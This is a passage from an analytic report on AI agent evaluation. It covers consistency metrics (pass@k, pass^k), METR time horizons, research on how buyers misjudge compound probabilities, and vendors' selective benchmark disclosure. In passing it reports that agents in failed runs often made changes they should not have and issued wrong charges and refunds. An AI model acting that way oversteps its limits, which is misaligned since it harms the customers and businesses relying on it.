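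Training can improve a model's consistency separately from its ability. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained further on similar tasks. Pass@1 rose from about 52 to 61 percent, but the two versions did not differ significantly on pass@5 or pass@20, so a buyer looking only at pass@20 would have missed the improvement. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes do.

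### Tasks with many steps

The same multiplication appears within a single long task. If a task has n steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the chance of finishing correctly is

p^n.

An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. To complete nine such tasks out of ten, the agent would need to get about 99.5 percent of its steps right.

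This chain formula, often used to argue that agents can't handle long tasks, assumes that no error can be repaired. If the agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors, the effective success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p)r. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) deliberately broke some of the agents' tools and found that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81 percent. With that recovery rate, the 20-step figure rises from 36 to 83 percent. The calculation is only an illustration, since Gupta tested older models and a broken tool is easier to notice than a mistake in reasoning.

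Thinkingbox better shows how wrong the chain formula can be. Claude Opus 5 made an average of 10.4 tool calls per run and got 1.7 errors back. If errors struck at random and every one were fatal, about 16 percent of its runs would succeed. It actually succeeded in 66.5 percent. Some of those errors were probably harmless, such as a failed search that the agent repeated with a different name, but the formula doesn't account for that either. Still, in 96 percent of the model's failed runs, Li and colleagues found a tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup that it didn't recover from.

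The formula also fails when steps depend on each other, and the actual success rate can then be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 95 percent of tasks and every step wrong on the other 5 percent. Its success rate is 95 percent both per step and on whole tasks, however long the tasks are.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how dependence between steps can make an agent less reliable than the chain formula predicts. It tested agents on industrial quality-control projects in which each analysis is valid only if an earlier check passed. If a measuring gauge turns out to be unreliable, for example, the agent should stop or change course. In matched situations, 13 models made the right decision 92 percent of the time when the check had passed and 19 percent of the time when it had failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly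 reported the check's result and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out. A buyer who measured the 92 percent and applied the chain formula would expect three such decisions to all be right 78 percent of the time. But if one of the checks fails, the project will go right at most about one time in five, however well the agent handles the rest.

### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

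Rabanser and colleagues argue that it has not. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, same cost (4 metrics) | Outcomes still vary a lot, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Broken tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions (3) | Most models cope with the first two; rewording still causes failures |
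| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results (3) | Confidence is closer to the true success rate, but often can't separate successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm follows (2) | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier team had checked for errors. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months. An overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

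Their metric for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A would therefore score 1 and Agent B 0.04. With only five runs per task, chance makes outcomes look more consistent than they are, so Agent B would score about 0.23 on average.

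Rabanser and colleagues argue that a separate reliability score is needed because current models are far from perfect. They accept that a model that never fails is automatically consistent, so reliability would come with perfect accuracy. Their argument is convincing, and Astra and Kimi K3 are a good example of why.

The distinction between accuracy and reliability is better supported than the finding that reliability lags behind. Accuracy and the reliability score are on different scales, so a smaller rise in one doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. Most models already score near the maximum for handling broken tools and changed formats, so that part of the score can't rise much. An agent also loses points for reaching the right result by a different route, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers. The team used one harness per benchmark and, where possible, settings that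 reduce randomness, so the results might differ in ordinary use. They also corrected a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation after publishing an earlier version.

Their newest models were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and some later results look better. Of the Thinkingbox tasks that a model solved at least once, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 25 percent all 20 times, and Opus 5 solved 60 percent. Among OpenAI's models, the share was 28 percent for GPT-5.4, 19 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's pass@1 is lower than that of either predecessor, so a buyer following that headline rate would have seen a decline even though the share of tasks solved every time had more than doubled.

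*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) also reports a case where a stronger model mainly gave more consistent results. Agents diagnosed the causes of software failures, with three runs per case. Moving from GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36 percent to 7–8 percent. With Luna, three runs of the same agent scored 62, 69 and 76 percent, so a comparison based on one run could easily have ranked the wrong agent first.

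Other recent tests also show large gaps between passing once and passing every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 passed every time. Improvements and declines nearly cancelled out, so the average score barely moved and hid the instability. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models in two harnesses on 17 engineering problems, and the best pass^3 was 78.8 percent, from Claude Opus 5. Compared with writing the code in a single pass, one harness raised pass@3 for all six models but raised pass^3 for only four. A better harness can therefore make an agent more likely to succeed at least once without making it more likely to succeed every time.

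Some recent models have improved mainly in reliability, while others with similar success rates remain erratic. Reliability therefore doesn't always lag behind accuracy, and buyers can't infer it from a model's release date or rank.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR describes agents by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by the time a human expert would need. It has each model attempt more than a hundred software tasks about six times each, then fits a curve that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.

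In November 2026, METR reported 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR had to write new tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old ones.

The horizon at 80 percent is much shorter than the horizon at 50 percent. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a difference of a factor of 5.5. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends. If the ratio for GPT-5 also held for the best current models, 27 hours at 50 percent would correspond to about 5 hours at 80 percent, though this is a rough guess because the tasks have changed.

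GPT-5's two figures also offer a test of the chain formula. If the model had the same small chance of failing for each minute a task takes a human, a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure is 25. GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than the formula predicts, and it must have failed less often on very long ones. One would expect this if some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy.

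Many businesses would want a 99 percent success rate. Extending GPT-5's curve that far gives a horizon of about half a minute, but that number shouldn't be taken seriously. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

An 80 percent horizon is an average over tasks of a given length. Agents like A and B could have the same horizon, so it doesn't guarantee how an agent will perform in repeated use. It also doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

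### When pass^k is too strict

Few users need an agent to succeed 20 times in a row. They can try again, run an automatic check, or have a person review the result. The choice of k is also arbitrary, and a large enough k makes almost any agent look bad. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time on every task has a pass^20 of 82 percent and a pass^100 of 37 percent.

The objection is right whenever a check is reliable and a failed attempt does no damage. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes. For that programmer, Agent B is much better than Agent A, because retries will eventually solve all of B's tasks but none of the tasks A fails. Similarly, Kimi K3 would beat Astra on Thinkingbox by 94 to 71 percent if the user had 20 attempts and a perfect check. The user would pay for the extra attempts, so the price per attempt matters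 too.

Checks often miss many failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found that 67 percent would have passed a simple inspection, which required that the agent end the conversation properly, change something in the records, and receive no error message from its last tool call. If a company retries Agent B until a run passes this inspection, and all correct runs pass it, only 69 percent of the accepted results will be correct, compared with 60 percent without any check. If the check missed only 5 percent of failures, 97 percent of the accepted results would be correct.

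Retrying can also make matters worse. In 43 percent of the failed runs, the agent made changes it shouldn't have. Thinkingbox resets the database before each attempt, but a real hotel or bank would have to find and reverse those changes before retrying.

Human review works best when people would read the output anyway. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely despite their errors. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but would be unacceptable without supervision. However, if checking a result takes a person as long as producing it would, the agent saves no time.

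| Use | Most informative measure |
|---|---|
| Code with good automatic tests | pass@k, with the cost of each attempt |
| Drafts that an expert will read and correct | pass@1, and how easily the expert can spot errors |
| Many small requests where mistakes are cheap to reverse | pass@1, which gives the expected number of failures |
| Unattended refunds, access rights or payments | pass^k for each kind of task, and the harm a failure can do |

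For the last of these uses, a vendor could often publish something better than an average with almost no extra work. Anthropic, for example, averaged five trials for its standard Mythos 5 scores. If a benchmark marks each trial pass or fail, those same trials show how many tasks the model solved every time, sometimes or never. Leaving those counts out is shrouding if enough buyers don't notice they are missing.

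## Do buyers misjudge compound claims?

A company that reads "58 percent of tasks" on a results page usually needs to know something else, such as how often the agent will get the same job right every day for a month. To work that out, the buyer has to judge how likely several things are to all go well. Psychologists have studied such judgments for more than fifty years, mostly by asking students about marbles and spinners, and found that people tend to be too optimistic. No published experiment appears to have tested buyers of AI products this way, so what follows about them is mostly inference.

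### Marbles and spinners

Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports experiments in which people chose between bets. One bet paid out if a single marble drawn from a half-red bag was red. Another paid out if seven draws in a row were all red, from a bag that was 90 percent red, with each marble put back after its draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although it wins only 48 percent of the time (0.9^7). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, although that bet wins 52 percent of the time.

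In both cases, people's estimates of the overall chance of success stayed too close to the chance for a single draw. They overestimated it when every draw had to succeed and underestimated it when one success was enough. A buyer who makes the same mistake with an agent's pass@1 will overestimate its pass^k and underestimate its pass@k.

Bar-Hillel's bets show the direction of the error but not its size, since the chances differed by only two percentage points. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked participants, mostly students in Oregon, to look at 12 sets of three spinners and estimate the chance that all three arrows would stop in the dark area. For each set, the true chance was 12.5, 1.6 or 0.2 percent.

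Fischhoff first tested participants against a very lenient rule, that three arrows can't be more likely to all land in the dark than the least likely arrow is by itself. Only 22 percent of participants followed this rule for all 12 sets, and 45 percent broke it no more than twice. Another 27 percent broke it at least ten times. They could read single spinners well enough, so their difficulty was in combining them. Stating the chances as numbers didn't help much, since 44 percent of the people in that group broke the rule nearly every time. Even the participants who mostly followed the rule judged the rarest events to be at least five times as likely as they really were.

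Fischhoff also describes an earlier experiment by Paul Slovic, in which people were much more willing to bet on four events all happening than on one event with the same overall chance. Four events with an 84 percent chance each are equivalent to one event with a 50 percent chance, so a vendor whose agent finishes half its jobs might impress more buyers by quoting 84 percent for each of four stages. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that compound numbers flatter a product. In these experiments the component figures misled people, and a vendor who published the compound figure would have spared them the calculation.

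Experience with the components doesn't seem to correct the error. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students in Basel watch marbles being drawn from five boxes, then estimate the chances for one box and for two boxes together. After a second round of draws, the students were better at ranking the joint events by likelihood, but their estimates for those events were still 17 percentage points too high on average, down from 18. For single boxes, the average error was only 3 or 4 points.

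Most of the students seem to have averaged the two chances instead of multiplying them. A formula that gives 80 percent of the weight to the less likely event and 20 percent to the other predicted their answers better than multiplication did. For chances of 50 and 80 percent, it gives 56 percent, while the correct answer is 40. The students didn't judge longer chains, but someone who averaged 20 steps, each with a 95 percent success rate, would expect the whole job to succeed 95 percent of the time, while multiplying gives 36 percent.

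In a second experiment with 41 students, some could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. Their average overestimate was 8 points, compared with 20 points for those who relied on memory. The improvement was uneven. In the last round, 8 of the 20 students who could see their estimates hardly ever rated a pair as more likely than the less likely of its two boxes, while 6 did so more than 90 percent of the time. Economists' models of myopic and sophisticated buyers assume roughly this kind of split.

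The students never saw marbles drawn from two boxes together, so they could not discover that their joint estimates were wrong. A company that runs an agent on complete jobs sees the joint result directly. The experiment therefore applies more to a buyer reading a launch page than to one who has used the product for three months.

### When sellers choose the presentation

Buyers of AI products also face a seller who decides which numbers they see. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) set up an online market of this kind with 401 sellers and 401 buyers in the United Kingdom. They were thinking of loot boxes, the packs of random prizes that players buy in video games.

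Each seller offered one buyer five lotteries. A lottery had a 1 percent chance of a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins, a larger chance of 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing. Depending on the version of the experiment, sellers could show the full odds or use one or both of two devices:

- They could merge the two winning outcomes, so that the buyer saw, for example, a 30 percent chance of "either 10 coins or 120 coins".
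- They could add the five best results from 400 random draws, which would typically include several jackpots. Buyers knew how these results had been picked.

Sellers used a device 77 percent of the time when they could only add the best draws, 79 percent when they could only merge the odds, and 91 percent when both were available. When they had both, their most common choice was to use them together. Buyers then reported how many jackpots they would expect in 100 plays and the most they would pay for one play:

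| What the buyer saw | Jackpots expected in 100 plays | Highest price, in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Full odds | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Full odds and the five best draws | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| Merged odds | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| Merged odds and the five best draws | 21.2 | 23.1 |

The correct number of jackpots was 1, and an average lottery was worth about 4.3 coins. Buyers were therefore willing to pay about three times the expected value even when they saw the full odds, and between four and six times with a device. Once Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues controlled for what buyers believed about the jackpot, the presentation no longer had a significant effect on what they would pay, so the devices seem to have worked by changing those beliefs.

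The last row is the most surprising. Suppose the five best of 400 draws are three jackpots and two prizes of 10 coins. A fourth jackpot would have been among the five, so the jackpot came up 3 times in 400, or less than 1 percent of the time. A careful buyer could therefore have worked out almost exactly the odds that the seller had hidden, but buyers who saw this kind of display believed, on average, that the chance was 21 percent.

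If an AI vendor records many attempts and shows only the one that worked, the demonstration resembles the five best draws. So does pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The merged odds are more like a composite index, or a success rate that gives trivial and valuable tasks equal weight.

The comparison has several limits, though. Lottery buyers hope for a rare prize, while most companies want an agent whose ordinary result is good, so a jackpot may excite people more than a working spreadsheet does. Buyers can also learn from a demonstration that the product can do the task at all, whereas buyers who had the full odds learned nothing new from the five best draws. And a user who can reliably check the results can run several attempts and keep the best one.

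The market was also simpler than a real one, because buyers couldn't compare sellers and no rival could gain by showing honest odds. Only one pair in seven played for a bonus, which averaged £2 for buyers. When both devices were available, sellers asked for 38 coins on average, far more than the average buyer would pay, so the experiment is better evidence about buyers' beliefs than about sellers' profits. The bias could be larger with AI products, because vendors don't always say how many attempts a demonstration took.

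### Silence and needless complexity

Unravelling requires buyers to assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people do this, using a game in which one player has private information and can reveal or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

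In a related experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), 294 people played 30 rounds, with the roles of sender and receiver assigned at random each time. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could make the report hard to read by splitting the number into as many as 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the number. The sender earned more if the guess was high, and the receiver earned more if it was accurate.

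If receivers had been suspicious enough, every sender with a number above 1 would have reported it simply. Instead, senders used more than five numbers over half the time. Most reported a single number when the secret number was 9 or 10, and most used all 20 when it was 1 or 2. This helped the senders, as receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the secret number was 1.

Feedback didn't solve the problem this time. Both players learned the secret number and how complex the report had been after every round, and receivers' mistakes shrank. But in the second half of the game, receivers still guessed too high often enough to make complexity profitable for senders with low and middling numbers.

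Most receivers knew that a complex report was a bad sign. After the game, they estimated on average that the mean secret number behind the most complex reports was 2.5, when it was really 3.6. Yet during the game, their average guess for these reports was 4.2. Jin and colleagues classified only 12.6 percent of participants as naive about why senders used complexity, but 33.8 percent overestimated how well they had done on an arithmetic test. A receiver who quickly added up 20 numbers and got 7 should have suspected an error, because senders rarely hid a 7 that way, but many trusted their sum.

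Professional AI buyers might fall into this second group more than the first. An engineer may know that vendors pick favourable settings and still feel sure that they read the footnotes correctly. The experiment gives no reason to think that distrusting vendors in general protects anyone from misreading a particular table. However, it exaggerates the vendor's freedom to add complexity, since all of the complexity in the game was unnecessary. By contrast, a note saying that two models ran at different effort levels adds complexity because the test was complicated.

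Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann studied vague reports rather than complex ones, and found that naive receivers did better under rules that required precision. A vendor's claim of "up to 90 percent" would be vague, while a report of 14 benchmarks with six exceptions would be complex.

### What is known about people judging AI

A few experiments do ask how people interpret the abilities of AI systems, but none of them tests a compound claim.

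*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) comes closest to answering this question. It examines how people generalise from what they have seen a model do, and how those beliefs affect where they choose to use it. It finds that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people give it, because they wrongly expect it to get some of them right. Someone who watches an agent solve a hard problem in a demonstration may reasonably conclude that it can handle an easier one, as a human expert usually could, and be wrong. But the finding is about which tasks a model can do, not how often it will succeed at one of them or at all of them in a row.

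Other studies use a single accuracy figure. Participants in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) made 40 predictions with an AI's help and then answered whether 80 percent accuracy was low, average or high for the task. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared a high-accuracy condition with a low-accuracy one. People in the low-accuracy condition agreed more strongly that the AI was worse than an average person, with a mean rating of 6.67 against 6.06. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so accuracy changed opinions, but not by much. Neither study shows whether someone who reads "80 percent" can work out what to expect over ten attempts.

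Surveys that ask companies what they expected from AI and what they got wouldn't show whether buyers misjudge compound claims, though they would be easier to run than experiments. A disappointed company may have misread the vendor's numbers, or it may have understood them but had messy data, untrained staff or a job unlike anything in the benchmark. Buyers also remember their expectations differently after a project fails.

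### Would professional buyers do better?

Businesses probably judge compound claims better than the students in Basel did. A business can try an agent on its own work before signing a contract, drop it if it fails, and read about other customers' experience. The students had none of these options and little money at stake.

Higher stakes alone may not prevent buyers from choosing badly. Jin and colleagues cite research on 23,894 employees of an American company who chose their own health insurance from a long list of plans. Most picked a plan that was worse than another on the list no matter what happened to their health, and overspent by the equivalent of 24 percent of their premiums. These employees were spending their own money, but they weren't professional buyers and couldn't test a plan first.

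Pilots help more with some errors than with others. A company that doesn't think to repeat tasks could run a careful pilot and still be badly wrong about reliability. Suppose it tries an agent once on each of 50 tasks and the agent succeeds on 30. That gives a reasonable estimate of pass@1, with a standard error of about 7 points. But it can't distinguish the consistent Agent A from the erratic Agent B, and neither could trying 5,000 tasks once each. If the company ran the same 50 tasks again, Agent A would give the same result both times on all of them, and Agent B on only about 26.

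Learning from use is similarly limited. The players who learned to distrust silence repeatedly found out what the silent player was hiding. An AI customer eventually learns how often an agent fails on its own work, but may never learn the score that the vendor left off the launch page. Shared results can fill some of these gaps if other customers measured the same thing.

A more basic objection is that the "correct" answer in the marble experiments may be wrong for agents. Draws from separate boxes are independent, but an agent's attempts and steps often aren't. A buyer who multiplies their probabilities can therefore be far too pessimistic.

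The Thinkingbox results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 show how much this matters. A buyer who knows only each model's pass@1 might predict that it will solve that same share of tasks 20 times out of 20. Another buyer with the same information might raise pass@1 to the twentieth power.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at face value | 58% | 57% |
| Forecast by multiplying | 0.002% | 0.0015% |
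| Tasks actually solved all 20 times | 46% | 13% |

For Astra, a buyer who doesn't multiply the probabilities is off by about 13 points, while one who does is off by 46. Multiplying works better for Kimi K3, with an error of 13 points against 44, so neither method is reliable. Psychologists count the failure to multiply as an error in problems about marbles, but it can bring a buyer closer to the truth when an agent is consistent.

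Buyers probably do misjudge compound claims, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are too optimistic overall. The shrouding account depends on that optimism, because if buyers were too pessimistic, vendors would have a reason to publish the missing numbers. OpenAI, for example, would gain from telling the second buyer that Astra solves 46 percent of the tasks every time.

### An experiment that would settle it

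An experiment could test this, and most of the material for it exists. Of Thinkingbox's 20 attempts per task, researchers could use ten to calculate the figures that participants see and withhold the other ten to determine what happens. Participants would include people who choose AI systems at work and, for comparison, members of the general public.

Each participant would see the same agents' records in one of five forms:

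| Version | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | pass@1 |
| Best of several | pass@10 |
| Every attempt | pass^10 |
| Composite | An average of this benchmark and several others |
| Full record | The number of tasks solved always, sometimes and never |

They would then forecast how many of 100 tasks the agent will solve on a single attempt, on at least one of ten attempts, and on all ten. Forecasts within five points of the result from the secret attempts would earn a bonus. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues chose not to pay for accurate beliefs, citing evidence that standard payment schemes distort answers, so a simple rule like this one would be safer than an elaborate formula.

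One wrong forecast wouldn't show that a buyer is biased, since a sensible person who sees only pass@1 will guess too high for Kimi K3 and too low for Astra. Researchers would need to average the errors over many agents. The errors should roughly cancel out if buyers merely lack information, but the average will stay above or below zero if they are biased. Assuming that forecasts differ between people by about 20 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two versions would take around 250 participants per version, or fewer if each person judged several agents.

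Forecasts might not affect what people buy, so participants would also choose agents for two paid jobs. One job would pay only if the agent succeeded on all ten secret attempts at a task, as a company might require for unattended refunds. The other would pay if any of the ten succeeded, which might be enough for a programmer with good automatic tests. Astra should suit the first job better and Kimi K3 the second, but their pass@1 scores are nearly equal. Before choosing, participants could give up a small part of their bonus to see the full record. Someone who knows that a number is missing and that it matters should be willing to pay for it, while a myopic buyer in Gabaix and Laibson's sense would not think to ask.

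Participants should repeat the choices over perhaps ten rounds and see the outcome of each. If the professionals' mistakes were optimistic on average, cost them money and persisted despite this feedback, that would be strong evidence for the shrouding account's claim about buyers. If they bought the full record early on and chose well afterwards, it would be hard to argue that vendors profit from confusion among customers like them. In a final stage, other participants could sell the agents and decide which version buyers see, with and without a competitor who can show the full record.

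## Have vendors moved towards bundled and compound claims?

If buyers misread compound numbers and vendors profit from this, we would expect vendors to use such numbers more than they once did. Their announcements would contain more composite indices and more scores for agents doing whole jobs, and fewer scores for single skills such as arithmetic. Vendors would also say less about attempts, settings and variation between runs, and would tend to leave out results on which their products did badly.

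Vendors publishing more agent scores would be weak evidence, because they now sell agents and have to measure them somehow. A pattern in which results they leave out would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can see it only if someone else has measured what the vendor omitted.

### What labs report at a release

No published count seems to track the labs' release tables from 2023 to 2026, so the evidence for a shift comes from partial records. One of these, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), lists 41 benchmarks, and at least one of eight large labs had published a score on 26 of them. The 17 that date from before 2024 all consist of questions or puzzles that a model can answer in one go. Of the nine newer ones, four set tasks that take many actions: Cybench (hacking), OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) and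 Terminal-Bench (command-line work).

The dates are for the benchmarks, not the announcements, and the list includes any benchmark that a lab reported even once. It therefore shows that labs took up agent tests as they appeared, but not how prominent the tests became. Composite scores are also not new. SuperGLUE (2019) averages several language tasks, and MMLU (2020) covers 57 subjects in a single score.

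*SLR-Eval* (2026) counts actual releases, though only for coding and only for one year. It covers 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026, and these were the most common benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Releases, out of 39 | Developers, out of 6 | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 6 | An instruction and a computer environment |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20 | 6 | A code repository, a reported issue and requirements |
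| DeepSWE | 18 | 6 | A code repository and a description of what to build |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 5 | A code repository and a reported issue |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14 | 3 | The same, in nine programming languages |

All of these test whether a model can finish a job inside an existing system. HumanEval, an older test of writing short functions, is not among the nine most common. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no HumanEval or MMLU scores for any of four leading models in August 2026. But the old tests fell out of use gradually. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists MMLU in several releases up to February 2026.

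Coding announcements have clearly moved towards agent tasks. There is no evidence of a similar move towards composite indices, because *SLR-Eval* excluded them and the labs' internal tests from its count. The best-known composites, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, also come from independent testers, not vendors.

Omissions are easy to overcount. As an example of selective reporting, Agarwal and Jain wrote that Anthropic does not publish scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But Anthropic had published one two months earlier, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.

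### Are vendors disclosing less?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators, is the only measure of disclosure covered here that researchers have repeated over several years. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it then fell to about 41.

Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in the researchers' method. In 2024 they began asking companies to write their own transparency reports, and companies disclosed previously unpublished information in them on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that sent no report.

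The new entrants don't account for the whole fall, because companies that the researchers had scored before also did worse. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power and energy use for training in the 2024 index but not in 2025. Still, much of the index covers topics like training data and energy use, and a buyer can learn little from these about whether an agent will finish a job.

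Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish many evaluation scores but say too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce those scores. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. The three companies rated highest for transparency, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask more questions, which would make shrouding harder there, but three companies are too few to show this.

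### Missing settings

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public records of about 100,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format and the limit on output length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the results. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside testers had included 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers 0.0 percent.

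That zero probably overstates the problem. Reuel and colleagues used a shared database filled in by volunteers and conversion software, so a setting that a developer mentions in a footnote or a long PDF may never reach it. Anthropic, for example, discloses effort levels and its practice of averaging five trials. A safer conclusion is that developers rarely publish their settings in a form that anyone can collect and compare. A buyer with only an afternoon to choose a model may be little better off than if the settings were unpublished.

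Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, so a buyer usually has nothing to check a number against. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time. The researchers don't say whether the developers' own figures were usually higher, so we can't tell whether the differences favored the developers.

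### Agents with no tests of their own

Tests of a model alone may not carry over to an agent built on it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56 percent), compared with about 8 percent of entries on all other topics. Developers described their products' features in detail but published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30.

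Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent, not about the model inside it. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish long safety reports. For many of the blanks, then, published tests exist but cover a different configuration from the one the customer uses. A blank also means only that the researchers found nothing public, so the developer may have run tests and kept the results private. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and four sent substantive comments.

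This is good evidence that vendors say less about agents' safety than about their features. But it describes a single point in time, so it can't show a decline, and it doesn't cover success rates. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 model cards. Technical topics appeared in over 90 percent of the cards, while critical safety topics often appeared in fewer than half.

### When leaving out a detail changes the conclusion

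Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three safety reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. For example, no report included a sample question or described what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

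OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 percent on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Each question in OpenAI's version had one correct option. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier version had hidden a real improvement, which matters because a model that is better at this work is more dangerous. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose the format to hide the improvement.

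Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. Two other developers had already published the experts' score for one of these tests, so including it would have taken Google almost no effort.

These omissions fit the definition of a shrouded attribute fairly well, because each was easy to fix and changed what a reader would conclude. But the companies were writing about danger, not advertising performance, so their incentives were different. Their reports were also among the most detailed available at the time.

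### Picking the best result

The best-known case of selective presentation is Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised a rating that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version customers could download ranked far lower. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version in a note, but the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted a customised model. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

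*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence of intent in any of the cases here, but it is a single remark about one launch, made after LeCun had left the post.

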